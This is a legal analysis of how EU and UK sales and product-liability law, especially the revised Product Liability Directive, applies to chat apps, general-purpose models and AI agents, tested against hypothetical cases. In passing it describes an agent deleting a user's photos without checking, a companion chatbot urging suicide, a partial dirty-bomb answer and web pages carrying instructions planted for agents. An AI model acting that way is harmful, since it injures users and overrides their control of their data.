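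Article 8 requires a continuously supplied service to conform for as long as the contract lasts, whereas a seller of goods makes its promise once. On the natural reading, if a use becomes normal during a subscription, the service must be fit for that use from then on. A provider that wants to withdraw a function must have a valid reason stated in the contract and must tell the user, who can end the contract if the change harms their use of the service in more than a minor way.

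### Can a service with known errors be satisfactory?

General-purpose models make mistakes, but the explanatory notes to the Consumer Rights Act say that reasonable people tolerate some faults in complex products. Buyers expect a few bugs in a newly released game, for example, whereas a song that stops before the end is unsatisfactory. The notes also apply a lower standard to a 69p app than to one costing £5.99. A subscriber to a provider's most expensive plan can therefore expect more than someone on the cheapest.

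Article 8 of the Digital Content Directive requires the qualities that are normal for services of the same type "and which the consumer may reasonably expect". Because a quality must meet both conditions to be required, a provider could defend an error by showing that every rival's app makes it too. The Law Commissions raised the same concern about the leaking car. The separate duty of fitness for normal purposes largely prevents this defence, since it does not depend on how well competitors do. If people normally ask chat apps about medicines and no app answers reliably, a court could find them all unfit for that purpose.

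A court can learn little from an overall error rate. If an assistant answered 98 per cent of all questions correctly but only 60 per cent of those about tax on foreign sales, the average would not show that it was unfit for tax questions. The kind of error also matters. Occasional errors are easier to reconcile with satisfactory quality when users can notice and correct them with little effort. A user can see that a limerick does not scan and ask for another, but someone who asks for a tax rate usually does not know it and so cannot spot a wrong one.

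Providers can point out that people often try the free version before paying. Under the British Act, the quality term does not cover faults that a reasonable examination of a trial version would have revealed. A few weeks of free use would show that the app sometimes makes mistakes, but probably not that it is weak on foreign sales tax. In the EU, the paid service must match any trial version, so a provider could not offer a strong model in the trial and then supply a weaker one.

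The outcome will often depend on the parties' records. If a fault becomes apparent during a continuing subscription, the Digital Content Directive requires the provider to prove that the service conformed, and the provider would need test results for the relevant kind of question. In the UK, the consumer has to prove the fault, but a court will presume that a fault appearing within six months of supply was there from the start.

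### When marketing promises more than the model delivers

Advertising can raise the standard, because under both the EU and UK rules a court takes account of public statements by the trader or the product's original maker. An integrator that sells a chat app to consumers may therefore have to match what the model provider advertised. The integrator is not bound by a statement if it shows that it could not reasonably have known of the statement, that someone had publicly corrected it before the sale, or that the statement could not have influenced the purchase.

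The British rule covers statements about "specific characteristics", which would include a claim about a particular use but probably not a general boast about intelligence. According to The Decoder, OpenAI marketed GPT-5 as especially capable with health questions. A subscriber who relied on the model for such questions could cite that claim as evidence of the quality she was entitled to expect, without proving that anyone had lied.

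Businesses cannot use these consumer rules, and their contracts often exclude most of the provider's liability. CMS's *LLM let you down* suggests suing for fraud instead, because a contract cannot exclude liability for it. It lists exaggerated claims, half-true answers to a customer's questions, silence about an obvious misunderstanding, and recommending the model for uses beyond its abilities as possible grounds. A successful claimant might recover all its licence fees and any further losses.

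It is hard to prove that a salesperson knew a claim was false. CMS expects claimants to rely on implied representations, which are statements a listener would reasonably infer from what the seller said or did. For example, a seller who recommends a model for reviewing contracts may imply that it knows of no reason the model cannot do the job. CMS takes the idea from disputes over complex financial products, including a 2023 case in which investors sued Credit Suisse over mortgage-backed securities. Their fraud claim, based partly on implied representations, failed at trial.

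### Case D for a consumer and for a business

In Case D, a four-person design company followed a chat app's wrong answer about tax on foreign sales. Suppose first that the user was instead a retired man with a paid subscription who asked how to declare dividends from foreign shares. In the EU, he is a consumer of a digital service. He did not tell the provider about his dividends before subscribing, so Article 7 does not help him. Under Article 8, he can point to the April surge in tax questions to show that tax is a normal purpose, and the provider then has to prove that its app was good enough at answering them.

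If he wins, his price reduction might be a few months' fees. The penalties and interest would cost him far more, and the Digital Content Directive leaves damages for such losses to national law. He could not recover the tax, because he would have owed it even with a correct answer. The provider will argue that he should have checked the answer. Under the British Act, he could treat the wrong answer itself as unsatisfactory digital content and claim damages as well as the price reduction.

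The design company's loss is larger because it also includes the tax, which the company would have added to its customers' bills if it had received the right answer. But its claim is weaker, because neither the Digital Content Directive nor the British Act protects companies as consumers. EU member states may extend the rules to small businesses, so the company should check whether its own country has done so.

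Otherwise, whether a quality term is implied depends on general contract law. In the English case *St Albans v ICL* (1996), faulty software overstated the number of local taxpayers and led a council to set its tax too low. One judge thought that a computer program was not itself goods, but that a court could still imply a promise that it would be reasonably fit for its purpose. He did not need to decide the point, and the software had one known job, unlike a general-purpose model.

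For a general chat app, the company would have to show that its contract promised competent tax answers. EM Law (2026), a British firm that advises on AI contracts, suggests that suppliers who claim to excel in a niche should arguably give customers stronger protection than those whose product suits many uses. It also warns that a business customer who agrees in the contract that some output will be inaccurate may be unable to complain about inaccuracy later. The company's best evidence would be an email exchange from before it subscribed, in which it asked the provider's sales staff whether the app could handle tax on foreign sales and they replied that it could.

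## Does the revised EU Product Liability Directive cover general-purpose models?

Only a customer can bring a contract claim, so if an agent wipes the files of a subscriber's flatmate, the flatmate cannot bring one. The Directive, however, gives a claim to any individual harmed by a defective product. The flatmate must first show that a product caused the harm.

Article 4(1) includes software in the definition of a product, which ends a long dispute over the 1985 directive (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). The European Parliament and Council deliberately left "software" undefined, but recital 13 gives operating systems, applications and AI systems as examples. Software is covered whether people install it, reach it through the cloud or subscribe to it. Free software, such as the free version of a chat app, can also be a product if the company supplies it in the course of business.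 The developer counts as the manufacturer.

Two exclusions complicate the Directive's application to AI. Under recital 13, information is not a product, so the Directive does not cover the content of an e-book or a media file. Under recital 17, the Directive does not apply to services as such, although it does cover a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. A chat app resembles both excluded categories, because it delivers text like a book and runs on the provider's computers like many services.

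### Software or service?

Cloud software is a product, while a tax adviser who uses software provides a service. The Directive does not explain how to tell the two apart. *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a European Law Institute paper by seven law professors, makes the most detailed proposal for doing so. The Institute is an independent non-profit that published its own draft of a revised directive in 2022. Its views do not bind courts, and it offers its test only until the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, decides the question.

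The Institute begins with the reason for holding manufacturers strictly liable. A manufacturer releases a product before other people use it, and so has a chance to remove the defects first. The test is therefore who uses the software. Someone who buys a car with faulty brakes uses a product, whereas a passenger in a taxi with faulty brakes receives a service from the company that uses the car. With software, a court would ask four questions:

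1. Who decides to use this software for the purpose, rather than some other means?
2. Who decides when, how often and in what circumstances it runs?
3. Who enters the prompts, commands or other data?
4. Who has the main task of overseeing and checking the output?

In Case A, the woman on blood thinners chose to ask the app rather than a pharmacist, picked the moment, typed the question and was the first to read the answer. Because she did all four, the app is a product. The Institute reaches the same result for a companion chatbot. In its example, a lonely person turns to the chatbot for company and advice, the chatbot strongly suggests suicide, and the person is severely injured in an attempt.

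Software can be a product supplied by its developer even when the organisation using it provides a service. If a hospital's AI system misses a tumour, the patient may have a product claim against the developer, but the hospital's reading of the results is a service. A patient who photographs her own skin with a cancer-checking app uses the software herself rather than through a hospital.

The four questions are harder to apply to agents. In Case B, the man gave one instruction, and the agent then chose and ran the commands that deleted his photographs without his checking them. The provider could argue that it was providing a service by tidying his computer. But in its example of a self-driving car, the Institute treats the owner as the user and the car as a product, even though the owner does not drive. The man likewise chose the agent and started it. The provider's argument would be stronger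 if its own staff had supervised the work, as a remote repair company's technicians do.

If a court did call a chat app a service, the Institute sees two other ways to bring a claim. The first relies on *Veedfald* (C-203/99), a 2001 ruling about a defective fluid made at one Danish hospital and used in treating a patient at another. The same local authority ran both hospitals, and the Court of Justice held that the authority had put the fluid into circulation even though it had not sold it. Similarly, a company that builds defective software for its own service could be liable as the software's manufacturer. The second treats the downloaded app as the product and the online service behind it as a component. The paper acknowledges that the Court might reject the first argument because the software is too closely interwoven with the service, and the second as far-fetched. Both arguments matter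 more for social media feeds, where the company decides what runs and when, than for chat apps.

### When is an answer only information?

In *Krone* (C-65/20, 2021), the Court of Justice held that wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had mistakenly recommended applying a horseradish poultice for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice injured her skin. Bertuzzi (2024), in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, expected AI companies to use the ruling to argue that a model's output is also mere information. He noted that *Krone* was a much simpler case and concerned a finished product, whereas a model may be a component of one.

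The Institute answers with three versions of the horseradish recipe. In the first, a social media platform shows a user's post in which a typing error has changed the treatment time from eight minutes to eight hours. The platform only displays someone else's words, so it deserves the same protection as a newspaper. In the second, the platform's AI system composes the recipe from various sources and gets the time wrong. The software's own operation causes the injury, so the platform is liable as the manufacturer of a defective system. In the third, the system writes nothing but shows only the faulty post, although several correct ones exist, because it was wrongly trained to prefer the longest treatment time. The Institute treats that selection as part of the software's operation too.

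Recital 13 brings software within the Directive because it can cause damage "through its execution", and a generated answer does not exist until the software runs. A provider could object that the same recital excludes information, regardless of who or what composed it, and that a wrong recipe is equally wrong on paper and on a screen. But that argument would also exempt the output of the skin-cancer app and most diagnostic software, which produce only information. The inclusion of AI systems would then mean little outside machines and other devices that act physically.

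The answer in Case A is therefore generated content. The classification is less clear when a chat app searches the web. An app that accurately quotes a medical page containing an error resembles the first recipe. An app that passes over five reliable pages to quote a bad one resembles the third. Most answers blend several pages into new sentences, which resembles the second. This problem doesn't arise in Case B, because the agent deleted files rather than giving advice.

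### Is the model itself a product?

The chat app is an AI system, a category that recital 13 names. The recital does not name general-purpose models, which the AI Act defines separately. In *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act*, Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell (2025) finds the Directive's wording inconclusive on general-purpose models and suggests two readings. On the first, the provider of a model is the manufacturer of a component. On the second, a company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further) for its own product may have substantially modified it, which would make the company a manufacturer too. Both could be true of the same model. She warns against presuming that the Directive's rules will work properly for general-purpose models.

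The definition of a component supports the first reading. It covers "any item, whether tangible or intangible" that someone integrates into or connects to a product, so a court would not have to decide whether a file of numbers is software. Whether the component maker then has to pay also depends on how the integrator used the model.

Whether a model is itself a product matters when someone adds it to another product without that manufacturer's consent, for example by connecting it to a smart-home system. Under recital 36, the injured person can then sue the component's maker only if the component is itself a product. The provider might argue that the model file is like source code, which recital 13 excludes, since the file does nothing until other software runs it. That comparison is weak for a trained model because the file holds the parameters that determine the output. *Defining AI Models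 and AI Systems* (2026) uses those trained parameters to identify the model within a larger system.

When customers pay for access over the internet, the provider runs the software that operates the model and often adds filters, so the whole package looks like the cloud software in recital 13. Whether the model file alone counts as a product therefore matters most when a provider lets people download it. Many of those providers would rely first on the exemption for open-source software.

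### Free and open-source models

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Recital 14 describes such software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, study, change and redistribute it. Uploading it to a public repository is not in itself commercial, and the recital presumes that non-profit organisations normally act outside business. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price or collects personal data for any purpose other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

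A university that publishes a model for researchers would probably be exempt. A company that gives away a model while selling hosted access to it has a weaker claim to the exemption, because free supply can still have "an economic or business character" under recital 26. Januschewsky, who builds software himself, believes that the business context of a free tool on a company's website matters more than the fact that it is free, though he is not certain. Some companies also restrict who may use their models or for what, and such a licence does not let everyone run the software freely. It is also unclear whether publishing a model's parameters without its training code and data counts as sharing its source code.

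The exemption protects only the people who release the model. Under recital 15, a manufacturer that builds the model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects, so a patient injured by the product can still sue the manufacturer.

### Which harms count?

Article 6 covers psychological damage only if it is medically recognised, which Recital 21 describes as certified damage that affects a person's general health and could require treatment. In the United States, people are suing social media and AI companies over addiction, anxiety, depression and suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, for example, parents claim that ChatGPT coached their son into taking his life. Under the Directive, diagnosed depression could qualify, but the Institute notes that anxiety or negative feelings below the medical threshold would not. Bereaved parents could claim for their own losses if national law compensates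 indirect victims.

The Directive covers damage to a laptop used for both work and leisure, but not the destruction of a file used for both, because legislators feared an excessive number of claims. A manufacturer can therefore be liable if its agent deletes a family video, but not if it deletes a freelancer's only copy of a client's drawings. The Directive also does not cover an agent sending the video to strangers, because that leaks the data rather than destroying it. The victim would need to use data protection law. The Institute observes that manipulation, another harm typical of AI, will often fall outside the Directive's list of compensable damage, as discrimination does.

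| Case | Does the Directive cover the product? | Does it cover the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A: the painkiller | Yes, as software that generated the answer | Yes, bodily injury, including medical costs and lost income |
| B: the photo archive | Yes, as software that deleted the files | Yes, if the man used the photographs only privately |
| D: the tax advice | Yes, the same chat app | No, because the claimant is a company and its loss is purely economic |

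Even when the Directive covers a model, the claimants in Cases A and B must still prove a defect and a causal link. In Case A, the woman swallowed the tablets herself. The Institute points out that the Directive does not settle whether a victim's own decision breaks the causal link between software and harm. That depends on national law, which varies between countries.

### Models already on the market

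The 1985 directive continues to govern products that reached the market before 9 December 2026. The date matters in Case B because the 1985 directive does not list data among the losses it covers. It also excludes the first €500 of property damage, a deduction the new Directive abolishes.

The supply of a chat app is harder to date than the supply of a kettle, because the provider may keep the app's name for years while replacing the model behind it, adding functions and adjusting the filters. Recital 40 treats a substantially modified product as new from the moment the manufacturer makes the change, even if the change comes from a software update or an AI system's continued learning.

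Article 4(18) takes its threshold for a substantial change from product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the risk or changes the kind of danger. If a provider launched a chat app in 2025 that could only produce text, and in 2027 added an agent that can delete files, the app would probably count as a new product, because the agent alters what the app does and creates a new danger. It would not if the provider had foreseen the function in its first assessment. This exception favours providers whose first assessments were broad.

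The result is less clear when a better model replaces the old one. If the replacement makes fewer dangerous mistakes and brings no new kind of danger, the update fails the second condition, and the app might remain under the 1985 rules. An injured user could argue that a different model is a different product, especially if the provider launched it under a new name.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds a similar problem in the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. The handbook's test for substantial software changes closely resembles the one in Article 4(18), but its drafters had occasional updates in mind, not agents whose behaviour keeps adapting. The date also affects how long people can claim, because the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, and a substantial modification starts a new period.

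### National laws

An injured person sues under the national law that puts the Directive into effect, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. Germany met this deadline: its parliament adopted the act on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, calls the act the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989 and notes that it expressly covers apps, cloud services and AI systems.

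Austria is late in implementing the Directive. Januschewsky reports that the justice ministry's draft reached parliament on 23 October and consultation closed on 12 November, but the government had not introduced a bill by 4 December. Until Austria implements the Directive, someone injured there by a new chat app would have difficulty using it directly against the provider, because EU directives generally bind states rather than private companies. Austrian courts would have to interpret the existing 1988 act in line with the Directive as far as the act's wording allows. The delay should not change the content of the eventual law much, since Article 3 forbids stricter or weaker national rules except where the Directive permits them.

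In 2022, the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but it formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between Parliament and Council, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in an October 2026 debate, and that a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

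## What safety can the public expect when almost any use is foreseeable?

A chat app can fall under the Directive and harm someone without being defective. Under Article 7(1), the claimant has to show that the app lacked the safety "that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that EU or national law requires. Specific legal requirements will help some claimants, but the woman in Case A, who bled after the app approved a painkiller, would rely mainly on what people are entitled to expect. Article 7(2) lists circumstances that courts must take into account, but several of them are hard to apply to a product with almost unlimited uses.

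### An entitlement rather than an opinion poll

Under recital 30, a court must analyse objectively what "the public at large" may expect, not what the injured person expected. The word "entitled" calls for a judgment about what people deserve. A survey therefore could not settle a case about a wrong medical answer, whether the provider used it to show that most users expect chat apps to make mistakes or the claimant used it to show that most users think the answers are always right.

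Courts still have to decide what an objective standard requires. Wagner (2024), a German law professor who analysed the new Directive, summarises American lawyers' criticism of such tests. They argue that asking ordinary people does not help, because ordinary people have no specific expectations about most products. If a judge decides instead, the phrase "entitled to expect" gives no guidance on which precautions to require. Wagner would have judges weigh the cost of each precaution against the harm it prevents, but national courts disagree about this method.

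The public can expect more safety from products that could do more harm. Recital 30 gives the example of life-sustaining medical devices, which can easily kill and therefore "give rise to particularly high safety expectations". By the same reasoning, the public may expect more care from a chat app when it answers a question about drug doses than when it writes a poem. The recital also allows a court to find such a device defective without examining it, if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Everyone who uses a given version of a chat app relies on the same model, so claimants may try to extend that rule to software.

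### Which uses are reasonably foreseeable?

Article 7(2)(b) requires courts to consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use". Recital 46 divides this into three parts:

- the use that the manufacturer's own information describes;
- the ordinary use, which follows from the product's design and construction;
- any other use that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

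The recital explains the phrase as used in a different rule, on when courts presume a defect, but courts would probably give it the same meaning in Article 7.

For a chat app, the first part covers the uses that the provider advertises, such as writing and coding. The second part is less helpful because it relies on a product's design to narrow its use, as the shape of a drill does. A chat app has an empty text box and a model that the provider has trained to respond on almost any subject, so asking about anything is arguably its ordinary use. The third part extends to uses that the provider discourages. A company may tell its customers not to treat its app as a doctor, but if it knows that millions of them ask about their health, it can predict that they will keep asking.

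The word "lawful" sets a limit. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) reproduces a 2023 exchange in which a man asked ChatGPT how to build a radioactive "dirty bomb" and got part of an answer. A provider can predict that some people will ask this, but building the bomb is a crime. If a criminal used such an answer to hurt people, the provider could argue that recital 46 excludes that use.

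The argument might fail. The circumstances in Article 7(2) are only examples, so a court could still ask whether the public may expect an app to refuse such requests. The Directive also protects people against some crimes. A product can be defective because hackers can break into it, and under Article 13 the manufacturer of a defective product cannot reduce its liability by blaming a third party.

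Recital 31 extends foreseeable use to "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances". Its examples are a machine operator whose concentration lapses and the predictable behaviour of children. For a chat app, the equivalents might be a tired user who reads only the start of a long answer and misses an exception at the end, or a thirteen-year-old who claims to be eighteen.

In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, failed to recognise a pedestrian correctly and killed her. The safety driver, who was supposed to intervene, had not been watching the road. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, although they also criticised Uber's risk assessment and the car's software. The prosecutor declined to charge the company. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) cites the case as an example of blame falling on the nearest human. Under the Directive,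 a court would have to ask whether the manufacturer should have planned for an inattentive driver. The provider of a chat app can likewise expect that many users will not check its answers, though a court may reduce the compensation of a user who was careless.

### Behaviour that changes after release

Three of the listed circumstances address how software changes after release and works alongside other software. Under Article 7(2)(c), courts consider the effect of any ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" once the product is on the market. Most chat models do not learn from each conversation, because the provider fixes the model's parameters when training ends and later replaces the model with a new version. The rule therefore applies more clearly to features around the model, such as memory. Suppose a user repeatedly tells an app that he wants short answers without caveats,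 and the app stores that preference. If he asks about a medicine months later and the app leaves out an important caveat as a result, what it learned after release has made it more dangerous to him.

Recital 32 goes further by stating that a manufacturer whose design allows a product to develop "unexpected behaviour" should "remain liable" for the harm that follows. Read literally, this could make a provider liable for all harm from unexpected behaviour, even if its product was not defective.

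A narrower reading fits the Directive better. The word "remain" suggests that the manufacturer cannot escape liability by arguing that the fault arose only after the sale. The European Law Institute uses the recital the same way and adds that a dangerous ability to learn could itself be the defect, but it insists that damage alone does not prove a defect. The provider of a model with fixed parameters has even less room to blame later events, because the model could have produced the harmful answer on the day of release.

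Article 7(2)(d) covers the foreseeable effect on a product of other products that people can be expected to use with it. In the Institute's view, it allows courts to judge a product as part of a network, including how well it withstands corrupt data from other software. This matters most for agents. In Case B, the agent that deleted the family photographs might have relied on a backup program that wrongly listed them as copied. The provider knows that home computers run backup programs and that these sometimes fail, so the public can arguably expect the agent to check that a copy exists before it deletes the original. Similarly, an agent that browses the web will encounter pages with instructions planted for it, and its provider cannot claim that such pages were unforeseeable.

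Article 7(2)(e) sets the date of the assessment. Courts normally judge a product as of the time it reached the market or, if the manufacturer kept control of it afterwards, as of the time that control ended. Under Article 4(5), the ability to supply updates counts as control. A chat app that runs on the provider's own computers never leaves the provider's control, so on the natural reading a court would apply the standards of the day the harm occurred. If researchers had discovered the danger of the drug combination in Case A a year after the app's launch, the provider would still have had to take it into account.

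The same rule affects new uses. A seller of goods is not responsible for a use that became common only after the sale. A provider that can update its app every week can see a new use spreading and respond to it, and the Directive lets a court take that into account. Wagner thinks only the moment of judgment changes, because the court still asks what the manufacturer could foresee at that moment. He also finds that the Directive in effect requires manufacturers to provide safety updates, because they are liable for harm caused by missing updates, even though it imposes no such obligation according to recital 51.

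Control is harder to establish for a model that people download. The provider can publish an improved file, but it cannot replace the copies on other people's machines. A representative of the US Chamber of Commerce told Bertuzzi that the concept of control ignores how software works, because people deploy it in different ways and its features depend on how they use it. A court could sensibly ask whether the provider was able to deliver the update to the copy that caused the harm. Recital 51 supports this approach, since it relieves a manufacturer of liability when the owner fails to install a safety update.

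### Whose needs count?

Although the test refers to the public at large, Article 7(2)(h) also requires courts to consider the "specific needs" of the group the product is meant for. The Institute mentions children, elderly people and other vulnerable groups, and products meant for them must be safer than those meant for the average adult.

A general chat app is meant for nearly everyone, so its provider might conclude that it has no special group to consider. A claimant might reply that the app is meant for each group it reaches, including pregnant women, people with depression and people who take blood thinners. The claimant's argument is stronger if the provider has marketed to the group, for example by advertising a study mode to schools or health features to patients. A product meant for a group has to meet that group's needs, as a toy does for children. Even without such advertising,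 the group's predictable behaviour still counts as foreseeable use, which is why a washing machine has to take account of children who climb inside.

The Directive disregards purely individual peculiarities, much as sales law did with the buyer of the tweed coat. Taking blood thinners, as the woman in Case A does, is not such a peculiarity. They are common medicines, and any provider answering health questions should have the people who take them in mind.

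Expectations may also vary with the supplier and the price. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* suggests that people will expect different things from a free chatbot than from a specialised paid one, or one run by a bank or a public authority. A bank's name on an app is part of its presentation, which courts must consider, and may well raise the standard. It is less clear that making an app free lowers the standard. A reasonable person may accept duller prose from a free app, but is unlikely to accept a greater risk of serious injury. Article 7(2) does not list price, although courts can consider all circumstances, and the Directive expressly covers free products.

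### Products meant to prevent damage

Defectiveness concerns safety rather than usefulness, but the Institute identifies one exception. Under Article 7(2)(i), if a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", courts must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. Recital 33 gives the example of a smoke alarm. A court has to ask what such a product is for, as it would in sales law. Wagner sees this less as an exception than as confirmation of a general principle that a product is unsafe if it harms someone's health or property simply by failing to work.

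The rule easily fits AI products that have a protective purpose and little other use, such as software that scans a child's messages for signs of abuse or a filter that blocks dangerous answers from other companies' models. A general chat app is not made mainly for protection, so a user cannot invoke the rule merely because the app failed to warn him about a gas leak while helping him with a recipe.

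Many chat apps fall between these examples because they contain a protective feature, such as a filter or a function that recognises talk of suicide and shows a helpline number. Article 7(2)(i) refers to a product, and the chat app as a whole does not exist to prevent damage. A claimant could argue that the feature is a component that does exist to prevent damage, and that its failure makes the whole app unsafe, just as a failed airbag makes a car unsafe even though the car is for transport. Even if a court rejected that argument, it would have to consider the feature as one of the app's characteristics.

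If only apps with a crisis function had to protect users in crisis, providers could reduce their liability by leaving the function out. A court can avoid that result by first asking whether the public is entitled to expect such a function in an app of this kind. If it is, omitting the function counts against the provider as much as a failure of the function would. If the provider has also advertised the function, for instance to parents, they are entitled to expect more.

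### Does open-ended use empty the test?

If a provider can foresee that people will ask about anything, every lawful use is foreseeable, and foreseeability no longer separates the risks the provider must plan for from those it may ignore. A ladder manufacturer can list the main ways people fall off ladders, but a chat app's provider could never finish such a list, and without one a judge seems to have nothing to measure the app against. Andrew Tettenborn, a law professor in Swansea, raised a similar difficulty when he asked Bertuzzi what safety people should be entitled to expect from a program that learns by itself. He added that it is hard enough to prove a defect in a normal product.

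Defining foreseeability narrowly leads to the opposite problem. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents under American tort law, points out that a developer cannot predict which error a model will make on a new input, and a user cannot predict the steps an agent will choose to carry out a vague instruction. If the law required foresight of the exact error, the provider could argue that it had not foreseen it.

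The dispute therefore depends on how generally a court describes the danger. Some scholars, including Lior, whom *Acting with AI* cites, think courts can ask whether a class of failure was foreseeable, even if the single instance was not. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), which discusses lawyers punished for relying on AI, offers a technical argument for this view: if a model's design and input can make fabrication a calculable result, it is an engineering risk rather than an unforeseeable accident. *LAAF* (2026) describes errors as a lasting property of language models, which engineers cannot find and patch like an ordinary bug. It adds that the same kind of error is a nuisance in casual use and a harm when much depends on the answer.

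The Directive's structure favours this approach. Article 6 limits compensation to a few types of harm, so a court can start with those harms and ask how a chat app might foreseeably cause them, rather than list everything people do with the app. It can then set aside limericks and most tax questions, but not uses involving medicines, self-harm, electrical repairs or file deletion.

Foreseeability is also only part of the test. Knife makers know that people will cut themselves, yet a sharp kitchen knife is not defective. Even if every use of a chat app is foreseeable, the court still has to decide how much protection the public is entitled to expect against each kind of harm. The Institute stresses that the standard is not absolute safety, and that errors are constant and largely unavoidable in software. The argument that the test is empty therefore shows that foreseeability has stopped filtering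 out claims, so more of the decision now depends on how much safety the public is "entitled" to expect.

Courts that look at types of harm still have to choose how broadly to define them. "Injury through bad advice" is so broad that almost any use could foreseeably lead to it. "A wrong answer about one patient's two tablets on a given evening" is so narrow that nobody could have foreseen it. "Wrong answers about combining common medicines" is specific enough for a provider to test for before release and monitor afterwards, so it is a fairer basis for liability.

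*Acting with AI* also objects that general foreseeability may show that a developer owed some duty, but does not help a court divide the fault between the developer, the user and anyone else involved. This is a serious problem in a negligence system. It matters less to a victim under the Directive, because companies liable for the same damage are jointly liable, and the victim can claim the whole amount from any of them.

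The provider's own documents can help to show what it foresaw. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that American courts routinely use manufacturers' internal risk assessments as evidence of known hazards, and cites a case in which oil companies' documents had acknowledged the risk of contamination. It would also use the AI's own predictions and the knowledge in its training data. In Case A, a lawyer could ask the same model what might go wrong if people on blood thinners asked it about painkillers, and use a sensible reply as evidence against the provider. But a capable model can predict almost any accident when asked the right question, so this evidence would again make almost everything foreseeable, whereas a risk assessment shows which dangers the provider's staff thought important.

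### The painkiller and the companion chatbot

Most of the test is straightforward in Case A. Asking about medicines is predictable and lawful, and bleeding is a bodily injury. Many people take blood thinners, and the danger of combining them with common painkillers is well known. The public can surely expect a chat app not to routinely answer this question with a plain yes.

The difficulty is that the app may usually answer correctly. Suppose it gives the right warning 9,999 times out of 10,000, and this woman received the one wrong answer. She could compare that answer to a single faulty bottle from a good factory. Wagner explains that for this type of fault, courts compare the item with the manufacturer's own specification, regardless of whether anyone could have foreseen or prevented the error.

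The product is the app, not the individual answer, and a user harmed by a wrong answer was using the same app as everyone else. A court is therefore more likely to ask whether an app that gives one wrong answer in 10,000 on the subject of her question is safe enough. The type of harm determines which error rate is relevant, but not what rate the public must accept. The acceptable rate may depend on what the court compares the app with, such as a pharmacist or a rival model.

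The Institute gives the example of a companion chatbot that strongly suggests suicide to a lonely user, and leaves national courts to decide whether the chatbot is defective.

The case for a defect is strong. A companion app is meant for lonely people, so their needs count under Article 7(2)(h). The danger is also already known, since Bertuzzi reported that a Belgian man had taken his own life in 2023 after a chatbot persuaded him to sacrifice himself for the climate. Most importantly, the court does not need to know what the app was for, because the public may expect it not to urge a user to kill himself, whether he wanted company, a recipe or help with homework.

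The product's open-endedness therefore causes less trouble here than in Case A. Anyone reading the conversation can see what went wrong, whereas a wrong answer about tablets looks just like a right one. Stanciuc's report on the October 2026 liability debate quotes a Green member of the European Parliament whose comparison fits this kind of failure: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". People know that a charger should not explode, but they have no comparably clear idea of how often a chat app may be wrong about drugs.

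Small changes make the suicide example harder. A general chat app might answer a factual question about overdoses from someone who says she is a nurse, or help a novelist with a death scene. It might also miss a hint of despair in a long conversation about exams. The app has not encouraged suicide in any of these cases, and a court would have to decide how much vigilance the public can expect and how many innocent questions the app should refuse as a result. Those decisions do depend on use. Expectations about types of harm are therefore enough for behaviour that no use can justify, but for most other failures a court has to consider the kind of request.

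### Waiting for the courts

The Institute accepts that the general wording brings "limited predictability" in cases that are not immediately clear, and expects most software cases to be like this. The EU's legislators chose not to divide defects into categories such as design defects and missing warnings, as American law does, so courts will decide almost alone how much safety to require. The Court of Justice can interpret Article 7, but national courts apply it to the facts, so a German and a Spanish court could follow the same interpretation and still disagree about the same chatbot.

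Other scholars also doubt that the old test is adequate without further guidance. *Product Liability for Defective AI* (Buiten, 2023) argues that courts will have to set an acceptable failure rate for autonomous systems and decide how closely users must monitor them. *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Nguyen, 2026) examines the Australian test and recommends that legislators reconstruct it for AI. *New product liability in the Age of AI* (De Boiscuille, 2026) calls the EU reform a "conservative modernisation" that brings AI within the rules but keeps their traditional structure.

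Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, would avoid the question for the most dangerous systems. He objects that liability under the new Directive still depends on a lack of safety, which he considers a poor basis for compensating harm from increasingly autonomous machines. He proposes that one operator, the company that controls a high-risk system and profits from it, should pay for the harm the system causes, regardless of fault. But the AI Act classifies systems as high-risk largely by their intended purpose, so his rule might not cover a general chat app, which has no particular purpose.

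Others disagree about whether general-purpose systems should have special rules. Fernandez (2023), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked the EU to adopt strict liability for all such systems. Hacker (2022) would apply the rules for high-risk AI, including liability, only when someone uses a general-purpose system for a specific high-risk purpose. Both wrote about the Commission's proposals, and neither idea is in the final Directive. Courts will therefore have to work with the general test, and *Large Language Models as Search Engines* expects them to need about as long as they took to settle the liability of search engines, more than ten years.

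## What should a model's safety be compared with?

A court deciding how often a chat app may be wrong about medicines could compare the app with a careful person doing the same task, with other models on the market, or with a safer version of the same model that the provider could have built. It could also make no comparison and ask only whether people must accept the risk.

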